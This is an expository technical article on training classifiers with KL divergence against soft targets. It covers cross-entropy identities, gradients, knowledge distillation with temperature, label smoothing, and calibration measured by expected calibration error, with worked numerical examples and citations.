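# KL Divergence from Soft Targets as a Training Loss for Classifiers

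## Soft targets, cross-entropy and KL divergence

A classifier takes an input and assigns probabilities to a fixed list of K classes. Most classifiers learn from examples labelled with one correct class each. A classifier can instead learn to reproduce a soft target, a probability distribution over the classes supplied with each example. The usual measure of the model's error is then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the target to the model's output. Image classifiers learn this way from larger networks or from the votes of human annotators. Large language models do too, since each step of writing is a classification over a vocabulary of words and word fragments. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) describes distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as a core part of how developers now build large language models.

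### Logits, hard labels and soft targets

The last layer of a neural classifier computes a raw score for each class. These scores are the logits z, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into the probabilities q:

q_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The logits 0.916, 0.405 and 0 have exponentials 2.5, 1.5 and 1, which sum to 5, so q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability, here 0.5, is its confidence.

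A hard label puts probability 1 on one class, y, and 0 on the rest, so the standard loss is −log q_y, where q_y is the probability the model gives y. Softmax cannot output exactly 1 from finite logits, so this loss never reaches zero and keeps falling as the logit for y grows relative to the others. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) identifies this as a cause of overfitting and overconfidence. A soft target that gives every class some probability does not push the logits apart without limit, because finite logits can match it exactly.

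Soft targets come from several sources, including distillation, in which a trained model (the teacher) supplies its output probabilities as targets for another (the student). In an example from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), a good network gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but one many times larger than its probability of being a carrot. The student can learn from these ratios, which a hard label discards.

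Soft targets can also come from human disagreement. If 35 of 50 annotators see a dog in a blurry picture, 10 a cat and 5 a deer, the target is t = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 such judgments on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, or about 51 per image. Other datasets have far fewer votes per example. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, used one dataset on the politeness of text that averaged 6.7 annotators per example, and seven votes give only a coarse estimate of the distribution. They nonetheless argue that where annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of votes is the correct target and the majority vote distorts it.

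Label smoothing needs neither a teacher nor a crowd. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture* proposed taking a small share ε of the probability away from the hard label and dividing it equally among all K classes:

t_k = (1 − ε) · [k = y] + ε/K

where the bracket is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the values used there, the correct class gets 0.9001 and every other class 0.0001. Mixup, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced, blends two training examples, inputs and labels alike, in the proportions λ and 1 − λ, with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1. A blend of 70% dog picture and 30% cat picture carries the target 0.7 dog, 0.3 cat.

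These soft targets hold different information. Label smoothing gives every wrong class the same probability, whatever the input. Targets from a teacher or a crowd contain information about the particular image, though it may be wrong. Peterson and colleagues object to teachers because nothing guarantees that the similarities a network has learned are correct. The calibration of the resulting model depends heavily on the source of the targets.

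### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Three quantities describe a target t and an output q. All logarithms are natural, and a term with t_k = 0 counts as zero.

Entropy: H(t) = −Σ_k t_k log t_k

Cross-entropy: H(t, q) = −Σ_k t_k log q_k

KL divergence: KL(t || q) = Σ_k t_k log(t_k / q_k)

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 for a hard label and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally likely. Cross-entropy is the average of −log q_k when the classes occur with the frequencies in t, and with a hard label it reduces to the −log q_y above. KL divergence is the average of log(t_k / q_k) under the same frequencies.

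The link between them takes one line. Since log(t_k / q_k) = log t_k − log q_k, the sum that defines the KL divergence splits into −H(t) and H(t, q). Rearranged:

H(t, q) = H(t) + KL(t || q)

The KL divergence is never negative. For any positive x, log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = q_k / t_k and averaging under t gives −KL(t || q) ≤ Σ q_k − Σ t_k. The sums run over the classes with t_k > 0, and the right-hand side is at most 0. The KL divergence is zero only when q = t, so the smallest cross-entropy a model can reach on a soft target is H(t), which is greater than zero.

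In the dog picture example, t = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the model output computed earlier is q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The totals are sums of unrounded terms.

| Class | t | q | −t log t | −t log q | t log(t/q) | q log(q/t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2497 | 0.4852 | 0.2355 | −0.1682 |
| Cat | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3219 | 0.2408 | −0.0811 | 0.1216 |
| Deer | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2303 | 0.1609 | −0.0693 | 0.1386 |
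| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.802 | 0.887 | 0.085 | 0.092 |

The target's entropy is 0.802, the KL divergence is 0.085, and the cross-entropy is their sum, 0.887. No model could reduce the cross-entropy by more than 0.085, so a value of 0.887 does not mean the fit is poor. Individual terms of the KL divergence can be negative, as the table shows, but their sum cannot.

For training, what counts is the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the logits changes the loss. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives log q_k = z_k − log Σ_j exp(z_j). Because the target sums to 1, the cross-entropy becomes −Σ_k t_k z_k + log Σ_j exp(z_j). Its derivative with respect to z_k is

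∂H(t, q)/∂z_k = q_k − t_k

When the target t is fixed, its entropy H(t) does not depend on the model's logits, so cross-entropy and KL(t || q) have the same gradient and train the same model. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026), which trains a language model against its own predictions, makes this condition explicit by blocking gradients through the teacher distribution.

The contrast between "cross-entropy" and "KL" is therefore mostly a contrast between targets. *ForkLeft* (2026), a paper on distilling language models, derives both gradients and attributes their difference to the targets. In the dog example, the gradient is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) with the soft target and (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with the hard label "dog". Training steps move against the gradient, so both targets raise the dog logit and lower the others. If the model reaches q = t, however, the soft-target gradient is zero, while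 the hard-label gradient is still (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1).

Hard labels can still represent a soft target if there are many of them. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, drew a new hard label for each image from its annotators' votes at the start of every pass through the data. They proved that the expected loss is the soft-target cross-entropy and the expected gradient is q − t. Sampling adds noise, which increases the expected squared length of the gradient by 1 − Σ t_k². For the dog picture, the squared length is 0.06 with the soft target itself, and sampling adds 0.46. Sampling adds no noise when all the annotators agree.

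The other choice that matters is the direction of the divergence. Forward KL, KL(t || q), averages under the target, while reverse KL, KL(q || t), averages under the model's own output and comes to 0.092 in the example. The two values are close here, but the objectives differ. Zucchet and Linderman proved that forward KL pushes a student's entropy above its teacher's, and reverse KL has no such guarantee. Papers use different letters for the target and the output, which makes the direction easy to misread. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture*, for instance, writes q for the target and p for the output.

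### Where the loss came from

The divergence is much older than its use with neural networks. Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, generalised Shannon's definition of information to study statistical discrimination, or how well observations distinguish one population from another. The older name "directed divergence" reflects its asymmetry.

Hinton and colleagues gave the loss its standard form for training classifiers on another model's outputs. They credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with showing earlier that a small model can acquire the knowledge of a large ensemble. Caruana's group trained the small model to match the ensemble's logits by minimizing the squared difference. One reason not to use the probabilities directly was that a confident teacher gives wrong classes very small probabilities. For example, it might give a particular handwritten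 2 a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7. The ratio between the two is informative, but probabilities this small barely affect the cross-entropy.

Hinton and colleagues soften the targets with a temperature T, which divides the logits before the softmax. At T = 2, the target (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) flattens to about (0.52, 0.28, 0.20). The teacher and student use the same high temperature during training, and the student uses T = 1 afterwards. In one test on MNIST digits, a small network made 146 errors when it learned from hard labels without regularisation, and 74 when it also matched the soft targets of a large network at T = 20. The large network made 67.

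Raising the temperature also weakens the gradient, which becomes (q − t)/T, where q and t are both softened. In the running example, the component for "dog" shrinks from −0.2 at T = 1 to −0.054 at T = 2, about a quarter of its size. Multiplying the loss by T² brings it back to about −0.21 and keeps the balance with any hard-label term steady as T changes. At very high temperatures, the gradient approaches a multiple of the difference between the two models' logits (once each set is centred on zero), so Caruana's method is a limiting case.

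Hinton and colleagues wrote this training loss as a cross-entropy. KL divergence appears in their paper only in a formula for combining the predictions of several specialist networks. Current papers usually write the KL form, as does *Knowledge distillation across teacher architectures for compact diabetic retinopathy grading* (2026), on models that grade eye disease from images:

L = α · (cross-entropy with the hard label) + (1 − α) · T² · KL(t_T || q_T)

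The subscript marks distributions softened at temperature T. The main experiments set α = 0.3. By the identity above, the change of notation does not affect training with a frozen teacher.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

A classifier can be accurate and still assign the wrong probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and the observed frequency of correct predictions, so about 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 should be right. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident when its confidence is lower. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) notes in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a model can be both, at different levels of confidence.

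The common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin B_m, and weights the gaps by the number of predictions:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, 60 at confidence 0.95, of which 51 are right, and 40 at confidence 0.70, of which 30 are right. If each group has its own bin, the accuracies are 0.85 and 0.75. The model is overconfident by 0.10 in the upper bin and underconfident by 0.05 in the lower one, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. If all 100 predictions are put in a single bin, the average confidence is 0.85 and the accuracy is 0.81, so the ECE falls to 0.04 even though the predictions are the same. Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023), in *Calibration of Neural Networks*, name this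 dependence on the number of bins as the main weakness of such measures. A low ECE also doesn't make a model useful. When two answers are equally common, a model that always gives each a probability of 50% has an ECE of zero but doesn't help distinguish between them.

The modern concern with calibration goes back largely to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). They found that most of the image and text classifiers they tested had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 4% and 10%, and that deeper and wider networks tended to be worse. On the 100-class image set CIFAR-100, the small early network LeNet had an ECE of 4.85%, while a far more accurate 110-layer network had 16.53% because it was overconfident. Their explanation is that, with hard labels, a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can reduce the loss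 further only by raising its confidence. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on the test data rose.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, is applied after training and leaves the network unchanged. It divides all logits by a single positive number T, chosen to minimise cross-entropy against the hard labels of held-out validation data. The division preserves the order of the logits, so predictions and accuracy don't change. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction that fits a matrix of weights to the logits, overfitted the validation data and raised the ECE to 25.49%. Temperature scaling assumes that the validation data come from the same distribution as the data the model will be used on.

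Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of temperature for calibration. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same parameter to test whether probabilities for yes-or-no events were calibrated. They also proved that raising T always raises the entropy of a classifier's output, unless all its logits are equal, and that no other linear rescaling of the logits leaves every prediction unchanged. Fitting T is normally easy because the loss is convex in 1/T. But if the model makes no mistakes on the validation set, the best T is zero, which gives every prediction full confidence. With a small validation set, this would make an overconfident model worse. Requiring T to be at least 1 avoids the problem.

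## How training on soft targets differs from training on hard labels

The gradient of forward KL with respect to the logits has the form q − t for every target, so training would settle where q = t if it ran long enough. This happens at finite logits if a soft target gives every class some probability, but a hard label would require infinite differences between logits.

### Where the gradient vanishes

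Because the gradient is linear in the target, every class contributes the gradient of its own hard label, in proportion to its probability. The total is zero only when q = t. Dividing one softmax output by another cancels their common denominator, so this condition fixes the gaps between the logits:

z_k − z_j = log(t_k / t_j)

To match the target t = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the dog picture, the dog logit must be log 3.5 ≈ 1.25 above the cat logit and log 7 ≈ 1.95 above the deer logit. The logits (1.95, 0.69, 0) satisfy this, and so do (11.95, 10.69, 10), because adding the same number to every logit leaves the output unchanged.

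With the hard label "dog", the gradient would be zero only if the dog probability were exactly 1. If the dog logit is g above the other two, the gradient on it has size 2e^(−g) / (1 + 2e^(−g)), which is 1 minus the dog probability. This is 0.21 at g = 2, 0.013 at g = 5 and 0.00009 at g = 10, so the gradient shrinks quickly as g grows but never reaches zero.

The loss has no false optimum along the way, because it is convex in the logits. Written out, it is −Σ_k t_k z_k + log Σ_j exp(z_j), plus a constant. The first term is linear, so all the curvature comes from the second. Along any direction v in which the logits might move, the curvature is

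Σ_k q_k v_k² − (Σ_k q_k v_k)²

This is the variance of the numbers v_k when class k occurs with probability q_k, so it is never negative. It is zero only when all the v_k are equal, which leaves the output unchanged. The target does not appear in the formula, so the loss has the same curvature for hard and soft targets at the same output. Convexity in the logits does not carry over to the weights of a deep network, so training can still end at a poor solution.

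The same expression shows which targets have a finite optimum. If the logits move a long way in direction v, the loss ends up changing at the rate

max_k v_k − Σ_k t_k v_k

per unit of distance. The second term is an average of the v_k. When every class has some probability in the target, this average lies below the maximum unless all the v_k are equal, so the loss eventually rises in every direction that changes the output. For a hard label y the average is simply v_y. The rate is then zero in any direction that raises z_y the most, and the loss keeps creeping down.

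A soft target that contains a zero behaves partly like a hard label and partly like a soft target with no zeros. With t = (0.7, 0.3, 0), the gap between the dog and cat logits settles at 0.85, while the deer logit falls without limit. Such targets are common because mixup blends only two examples and a handful of annotators will rarely use every class.

### Why hard labels keep raising the logits

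A network computes the logits of all examples from the same weights, so contradictory examples could in principle keep the logits from growing. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied a case without such contradictions. They used a linear classifier with two classes and linearly separable data, meaning that some weight vector classifies every training example correctly. Moving the weights along that vector lowers the loss on every example, so the gradient is never zero at finite weights, and under gradient descent the weights grow forever.

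After n training steps, the weight vector is approximately ŵ log n, where ŵ points in the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin and is scaled to give a logit gap of 1 on the examples nearest the boundary. The gap on those examples therefore grows like log n, so ten times as many steps add about 2.3 to it, and the probability of the wrong class falls like 1/n.

The direction of the weights improves much more slowly than the loss falls. After n steps, the error in the direction is of order 1/log n, while the loss is of order 1/n. Continued training can therefore still reduce mistakes on new data long after the training loss is close to zero, while confidence keeps rising. This fits the training run of Guo and colleagues in which the test error fell as the test cross-entropy rose. The theorem covers plain gradient descent without a penalty on large weights. Soudry and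 colleagues extended it to several classes and, in a restricted setting, to one layer of a deep network, but other optimisers such as Adam can converge to a different direction.

Soft targets prevent the drift even on separable data. If the targets give every class some probability, moving a linear classifier's weights far enough in any direction that changes its outputs on the training examples raises the loss, by the argument about rates above. The loss therefore has a minimum at finite weights.

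### The loss averages its targets

The same input may come with different targets, from different annotators or different teachers. Suppose it appears n times with targets t⁽¹⁾, …, t⁽ⁿ⁾, whose average is t̄. The model returns the same q each time. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the average loss is H(t̄, q), and its minimum lies at q = t̄. In terms of KL divergence:

(1/n) Σ_i KL(t⁽ⁱ⁾ || q) = KL(t̄ || q) + (1/n) Σ_i KL(t⁽ⁱ⁾ || t̄)

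The last term measures how much the targets disagree and does not depend on the model. If two groups of annotators give the distributions (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), training on both has the same effect as training on their average, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Reverse KL has a different gradient and does not average its targets this way.

A hard label is a soft target that puts all its probability on one class. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible classifier trained on hard labels would still learn the true class probabilities. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* that the expected loss on new data already contains a soft target, because it weights the loss on each label by the probability that the label occurs with the given input. Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026) prove in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*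 that, over the whole population, training on hard labels and training on true class probabilities have the same best model, provided the model can express those probabilities.

At temperature 1, a loss that combines a hard label with a soft target is equivalent to a single loss on their weighted average, so training has one consistent target even when the two pull a probability in opposite directions. In *Adaptive Regularization of Labels*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2019) consider an output of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a soft target of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and call the two terms contradictory because the soft target lowers the first probability and the hard label raises it. With equal weights, the average target is (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), and training raises the first probability from 0.7 to 0.8. Hinton and colleagues wanted a compromise of this kind. A small model usually cannot match its teacher exactly,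 and they found that erring towards the correct answer helped, though they got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the hard label.

### Ten votes, used in three ways

Suppose ten annotators label the dog picture, and seven vote for dog, two for cat and one for deer. A developer can keep the votes as ten hard labels, merge them into one soft target, or keep only the majority label.

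| Training data | Gradient at q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Lowest possible cross-entropy | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten votes as ten hard labels | Dog vote: (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1); cat vote: (0.7, −0.8, 0.1); deer vote: (0.7, 0.2, −0.9) | 0.802 per vote | q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) |
| One soft target | (0, 0, 0) | 0.802 | q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) |
| Majority label only | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0, never reached | q = (1, 0, 0), at infinite logits |

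The ten hard labels and the soft target share an optimum. At that optimum, the seven dog gradients, two cat gradients and one deer gradient sum to zero, so a training step that averages all ten votes has exactly the gradient of the soft target. A step that uses one vote at a time has a nonzero gradient even at the optimum, with an average squared length of 0.46 by Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's formula. Averaging k independently drawn votes divides this figure by k. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) shows that the same rule holds in linear regression for a student that learns from the average of k teacher responses.

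The shared optimum also depends on the ten copies being identical inputs. Image training pipelines commonly crop and flip each picture at random, which makes the ten copies slightly different. A large network can then learn a separate answer for each one and push the loss below 0.802. This is more likely when ten similar photographs have one vote each, as in most datasets, because they differ more than altered copies of one picture do. According to Morad and colleagues, when the targets are the true class probabilities, the best model for new data also has the lowest possible loss on any training set. With hard labels, an overfitted model often has a lower training loss than the best model. A network can memorise true probabilities too, but in that case it memorises the distribution it should learn.

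Training on the majority label has a different optimum. The three dissenting votes are discarded before training, so more data cannot recover them, and a model that fits the label perfectly gives "dog" a probability of 100% when only 70% of the votes were for "dog". The predicted class is still "dog" in all three cases. A developer who needs only the most likely class may lose nothing by using the majority label, but the probabilities will be wrong.

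In *Distilling Double Descent*, Cotter, Menon and colleagues (2021) trained very large teachers, used them to label a separate, larger pool of images, and trained students on those labels. On ImageNet the teachers learned from about 256,000 images and the students from about 1,025,000. On ImageNet and a set of house-number photographs, but not on CIFAR-10, small students trained on hard labels, meaning only the teacher's top class, beat equally small models trained on the original labels. Each curve came from a single run. These experiments show that hard labels can suffice when unlabelled data are plentiful, but soft labels gave more accurate students throughout.

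### Information and noise

Hinton and colleagues argued for learning from soft targets because each example carries more information and the gradient varies less between examples. One of their tests on handwritten digits isolates the first effect. They removed every picture of a 3 from the student's training data. With hard labels, a student trained on this data would only receive gradients that lower the logit for 3. The student trained on soft targets made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of those 133 errors occurred because the network's bias for 3 was too low. After the researchers raised the bias by 3.5, the student misread only 14 threes. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher assigned to 3 on pictures of other digits.

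Menon and colleagues turned the second reason into a theorem. The variance of the loss on a randomly drawn example has two parts:

Var(loss) = Var(average loss for input x) + average over x of Var(loss | x)

The second part of the variance exists only because the label for a given input is a random draw. For the dog picture at q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the loss is 0.69, 1.20 or 1.61, depending on which label is drawn. Its mean is 0.887 and its variance is 0.099. With the true probabilities as the target, the loss is 0.887 every time. The hard-label and soft-target losses both estimate the loss on new data correctly on average, but the soft-target estimate has less variance. This advantage disappears if every input has only one possible label.

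A teacher's probabilities rarely match the true ones. Menon and colleagues show that the expected squared gap between the student's training loss and its true risk is at most the sum of a variance term, which shrinks in proportion to 1/N with N examples, and a term for the teacher's distance from the true probabilities, which does not shrink as N grows. Hard labels are noisy but right on average, so with enough data they estimate the risk better than a teacher whose probabilities are wrong.

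Their experiments agree with this. On synthetic data with known probabilities, a linear student benefited clearly from training on the true probabilities when it had few examples, and the gap narrowed as the number of examples grew. They then distorted the teacher's probabilities without changing its predicted classes, and the student did best with no distortion. On CIFAR-100, a 14-layer teacher produced a better 8-layer student than deeper, more accurate teachers did, and that teacher also had the lowest log-loss on the test data. The theory assumes a bounded loss and separate training data for teacher and student, but much distillation work does not use separate data. The bounds are only upper bounds, so a poor teacher may do less harm than they allow.

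The review *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) classifies this argument as mainly about risk. Morad and colleagues apply the idea to training with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from a few randomly chosen examples at a time. With a constant step size and hard labels, the model approaches the optimum and then keeps bouncing around it, at an average squared distance proportional to the step size and the gradient noise. With true probabilities as targets, every example has zero gradient at the optimum, as in the table above, and the bound on the distance shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that the student can express the true probabilities and that the loss is well-behaved as a function of the weights, and no one can guarantee either for a real network.

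They also calculated how accurate a teacher must be to give less noisy targets than hard labels. If the teacher's errors average to zero and have variance ν in each class, the noise from class k is proportional to ν/p_k², where p_k is the true probability. With hard labels it is proportional to 1/p_k. The teacher's targets are therefore always less noisy if ν is below the smallest class probability, which is 0.1 for the dog picture. This requirement is loose, since it permits typical errors of 0.3. But the assumption that errors average to zero excludes overconfidence, the most common fault of neural teachers, because an overconfident teacher consistently errs in the same direction.

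This suggests choosing a teacher for the quality of its probabilities rather than its accuracy. Morad and colleagues tried Bayesian teachers, which average their predictions over many plausible settings of the weights, on 12 teacher-student pairs on CIFAR-100. In one pair, switching to a Bayesian teacher raised the teacher's accuracy from 75.41% to 75.67% and the student's from 69.36% to 73.63%. Another method, which takes less computation, converts a finished network into a Bayesian one. It made every teacher slightly less accurate but improved the student in 11 of the 12 pairs.

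Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, reach a more sceptical conclusion, that distillation speeds up training but does not lead to a better model. They studied generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, with a teacher that uses all the features of the input and a student that uses only some of them. Once the teacher has converged, its errors on the training data are uncorrelated with every feature it uses, including all of the student's. The student therefore has the same optimum whether it learns from the teacher or from the original labels. Learning from the teacher does reduce the noise during training, by at least an amount that reflects the variance of the labels.

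Their experiments support the prediction about speed. On pictures of clothing, distilled students converged in fewer steps at every size tested. They then trained a small GPT-2 language model on text sorted into sets by how unpredictable the next word was. On every set, the model needed fewer steps with a teacher than without one, and the reduction was largest on the least predictable text.

The disagreement with Menon and colleagues comes from a difference in the information the teacher provides. In the convergence theorem for a fixed dataset, the teacher is trained on the same labels as the student, so it adds no information. In Menon's synthetic test, the teacher supplies the true probabilities, which can't be determined from a few labels. Soft targets from a teacher trained on more data, or from a crowd of annotators, also contain information that the student's labels lack, so they can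 improve the final model as well as speed up training.

### Smaller networks

Neither argument explains why, when data are ample, a small student trained on soft targets often does better than an equally small network trained on hard labels. Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, directly study the number of neurons. Their student is a binary classifier with one hidden layer, and training may move each neuron only a limited distance from its random starting point. The teacher is an idealised, infinitely wide network. The margin γ measures how well the classes separate, so a small γ means a hard problem.

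They prove that, ignoring constants and logarithms, 1/(γ²ε) neurons are enough to bring the average training error below ε with soft labels, compared with 1/γ⁴ with hard labels. At a margin of γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 neurons against 10,000. The difference comes from how far each proof lets the neurons move from their starting point. Neurons that stay near it keep the useful features they began with, but fitting hard labels takes large logits, which need large changes in the weights. To reach an average loss of 0.1 at this margin, the hard-label proof lets the neurons move about 67 times as far as the soft-label proof does.

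Both figures are numbers of neurons that suffice, and nobody has shown that hard labels need so many. The order reverses for small errors. At γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the soft-label figure is 100,000, while the hard-label figure is still about 10,000. The idealised teacher is also much less confident than the networks that usually serve as teachers, because its logits never exceed 1 in absolute value, which limits its confidence to 73%.

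As expected, soft labels helped more when the student was smaller and when the digits were easily confused. Mandal and colleagues trained tiny networks to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using a 512-neuron teacher to produce the soft labels. With four neurons, the student reached 95.62% accuracy with soft labels and 88.84% with hard ones. Without the easily confused digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, the figures were 95.83% and 93.04%. With eight neurons, the gap on all digits was under one percentage point.

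### Students do not land exactly on the target

Training on soft targets may not reach the finite optimum. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) compared teachers and students example by example in more than 20 image and text settings. On images where the teacher had low confidence, the student was often even less confident. In most of the language tasks, the student was more confident than the teacher on examples where the teacher was already confident. These differences appeared even when the two networks had the same architecture, and often on examples the student had trained on.

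Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the student's deviation from its teacher to gradient descent, which learns the dominant patterns in the data first and the weak ones later. If the teacher stops when it has learned 95% of a strong pattern and 26% of a weak one, a student that trains for as long on the teacher's outputs learns the same fractions of what the teacher learned, or 90% of the strong pattern and 7% of the weak one. They prove this for linear regression and observe it in small neural networks with cross-entropy. The deviation can help because the weak patterns are often noise, and students sometimes surpass teachers with the same architecture.

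### Temperature inside the loss

Softening the teacher and student outputs with a temperature T adds a factor of 1/T to the gradient. The difference q_T − t_T also shrinks roughly as 1/T as both distributions approach the uniform one, so developers multiply the loss by T² to compensate. The table uses the dog picture with the output q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

| T | Softened target | Softened output | Gradient | Gradient × T² |
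|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.200, 0.100) | (0.500, 0.300, 0.200) | (−0.200, 0.100, 0.100) | (−0.200, 0.100, 0.100) |
| 2 | (0.523, 0.279, 0.198) | (0.415, 0.322, 0.263) | (−0.054, 0.021, 0.033) | (−0.215, 0.085, 0.130) |
| 10 | (0.370, 0.326, 0.304) | (0.349, 0.332, 0.319) | (−0.0020, 0.0006, 0.0014) | (−0.203, 0.058, 0.145) |
| Limit | uniform | uniform | 0 | (−0.197, 0.050, 0.146) |

Without the T² multiplier, raising T from 1 to 10 in a loss that combines hard and soft targets would cut the influence of the soft targets about a hundredfold.

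The last row comes from an approximation. For large T, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T. Inserting this into the softmax gives a gradient, after multiplication by T², of

(1/K) · [(z_k − z̄) − (v_k − v̄)]

where v are the teacher's logits and the bars mark averages over the classes. This is the gradient of a squared difference like the one Caruana's group minimised, but between centred logits. Chen, Wang and Chen (2021), in *Exploring the connection between knowledge distillation and logits matching*, showed that the centring is unnecessary if the two averages are equal at the start of training, since the components of q − t always sum to zero and the average gradient on the logits vanishes.

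Temperature therefore controls how much each error counts. At T = 1, the cat and deer logits in the table get gradients of the same size, because both probabilities are off by 0.1. In the high-temperature limit, the deer logit's gradient is almost three times the cat's, because the deer logit is further off. Raising the temperature increases the influence of classes with tiny probabilities the most. For the earlier handwritten 2, T = 20 raises the one-in-a-million and one-in-a-billion probabilities to about 50% and 35% of the top class's probability.

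Matching the teacher's very low logits is useful only if they carry information. Hinton and colleagues point out that the teacher's own training hardly constrained these logits, so they may be mostly noise. In their digit experiments, students with at least 300 units in each of two hidden layers did about equally well at every temperature above 8. With 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best, probably because a network that small has no capacity to spare for fitting the low logits.

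Adding a hard-label term means the average target described above no longer exists unless T = 1, because the two terms act on different outputs, q and q_T. Ding and colleagues derive a formula for the combined optimum by treating these outputs as the same, which can make it quite inaccurate. For example, suppose a two-class teacher gives probabilities (0.8, 0.2), the hard label is the first class, T = 2, and the hard-label term and the T²-scaled soft term have equal weight. Their formula gives the first class a probability of 0.78, but solving for a zero gradient gives 0.88.

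When both models are softened, the student matches its target if its logits z equal the teacher's logits v up to a constant, so at T = 1 it reproduces the teacher's original probabilities. Softening only the teacher makes the student learn the logits v/T instead, so it remains less confident than the teacher after training. *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015) gives an example of a teacher output, (0.95, 0.04, 0.01), that softens to (0.64, 0.22, 0.14) at T = 3. A student that matched its target perfectly would give the first class 95% in use if both models had been softened, and 64% if only the teacher had. Softening only the teacher also removes the factor 1/T from the gradient, which becomes q − t_T, so the loss doesn't need the T² multiplier.

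*Logit Standardization in Knowledge Distillation* (2024) derives the softmax from the principle of maximum entropy and concludes that the temperature can differ between teacher and student, and from one example to the next. The student's optimal logits are (T_s/T_t) · v, up to an additive constant, where v is the teacher's logits and T_t and T_s are the teacher's and student's temperatures, so the ratio T_s/T_t determines how confident the student becomes.

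The right ratio depends on the teacher. If the teacher's probabilities are already good, softening them without also softening the student's makes the target worse. If the teacher is overconfident, softening brings the target closer to the true probabilities, and the student should learn the softened probabilities. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) uses this statistical view to justify dropping the student's temperature. Menon and colleagues tested this view with a 32-layer teacher and a 14-layer student on CIFAR-100. Among temperatures from 1 to 5, the teacher's probabilities had the smallest squared error against the test labels at T = 2. The student was most accurate at T = 3, and its accuracy fell rapidly at higher temperatures.

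## When KL divergence and cross-entropy are not interchangeable

Cross-entropy exceeds forward KL by the target's entropy, H(t), so the two losses train the same model only if training cannot change H(t). This is true when the target comes from a frozen teacher or a table of annotators' votes, but not when the network computes the target with the weights it is learning.

### Targets that depend on the trained weights

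Suppose the target is itself a softmax output, t = softmax(v), and the logits v come from the network in training. The gradient on the model's logits z is still q − t for both losses. The gradients on the target's logits differ:

Forward KL: t_k · [log(t_k / q_k) − KL(t || q)]

Cross-entropy: t_k · [−log q_k − H(t, q)]

Subtracting the KL gradient from the cross-entropy gradient leaves t_k · [−log t_k − H(t)], the gradient of the target's entropy. The table gives both gradients for the dog picture, with t = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

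| Loss | Gradient on v when q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Gradient on v when q = t |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | (0.176, −0.098, −0.078) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Cross-entropy | (−0.136, 0.063, 0.072) | (−0.312, 0.162, 0.150) |

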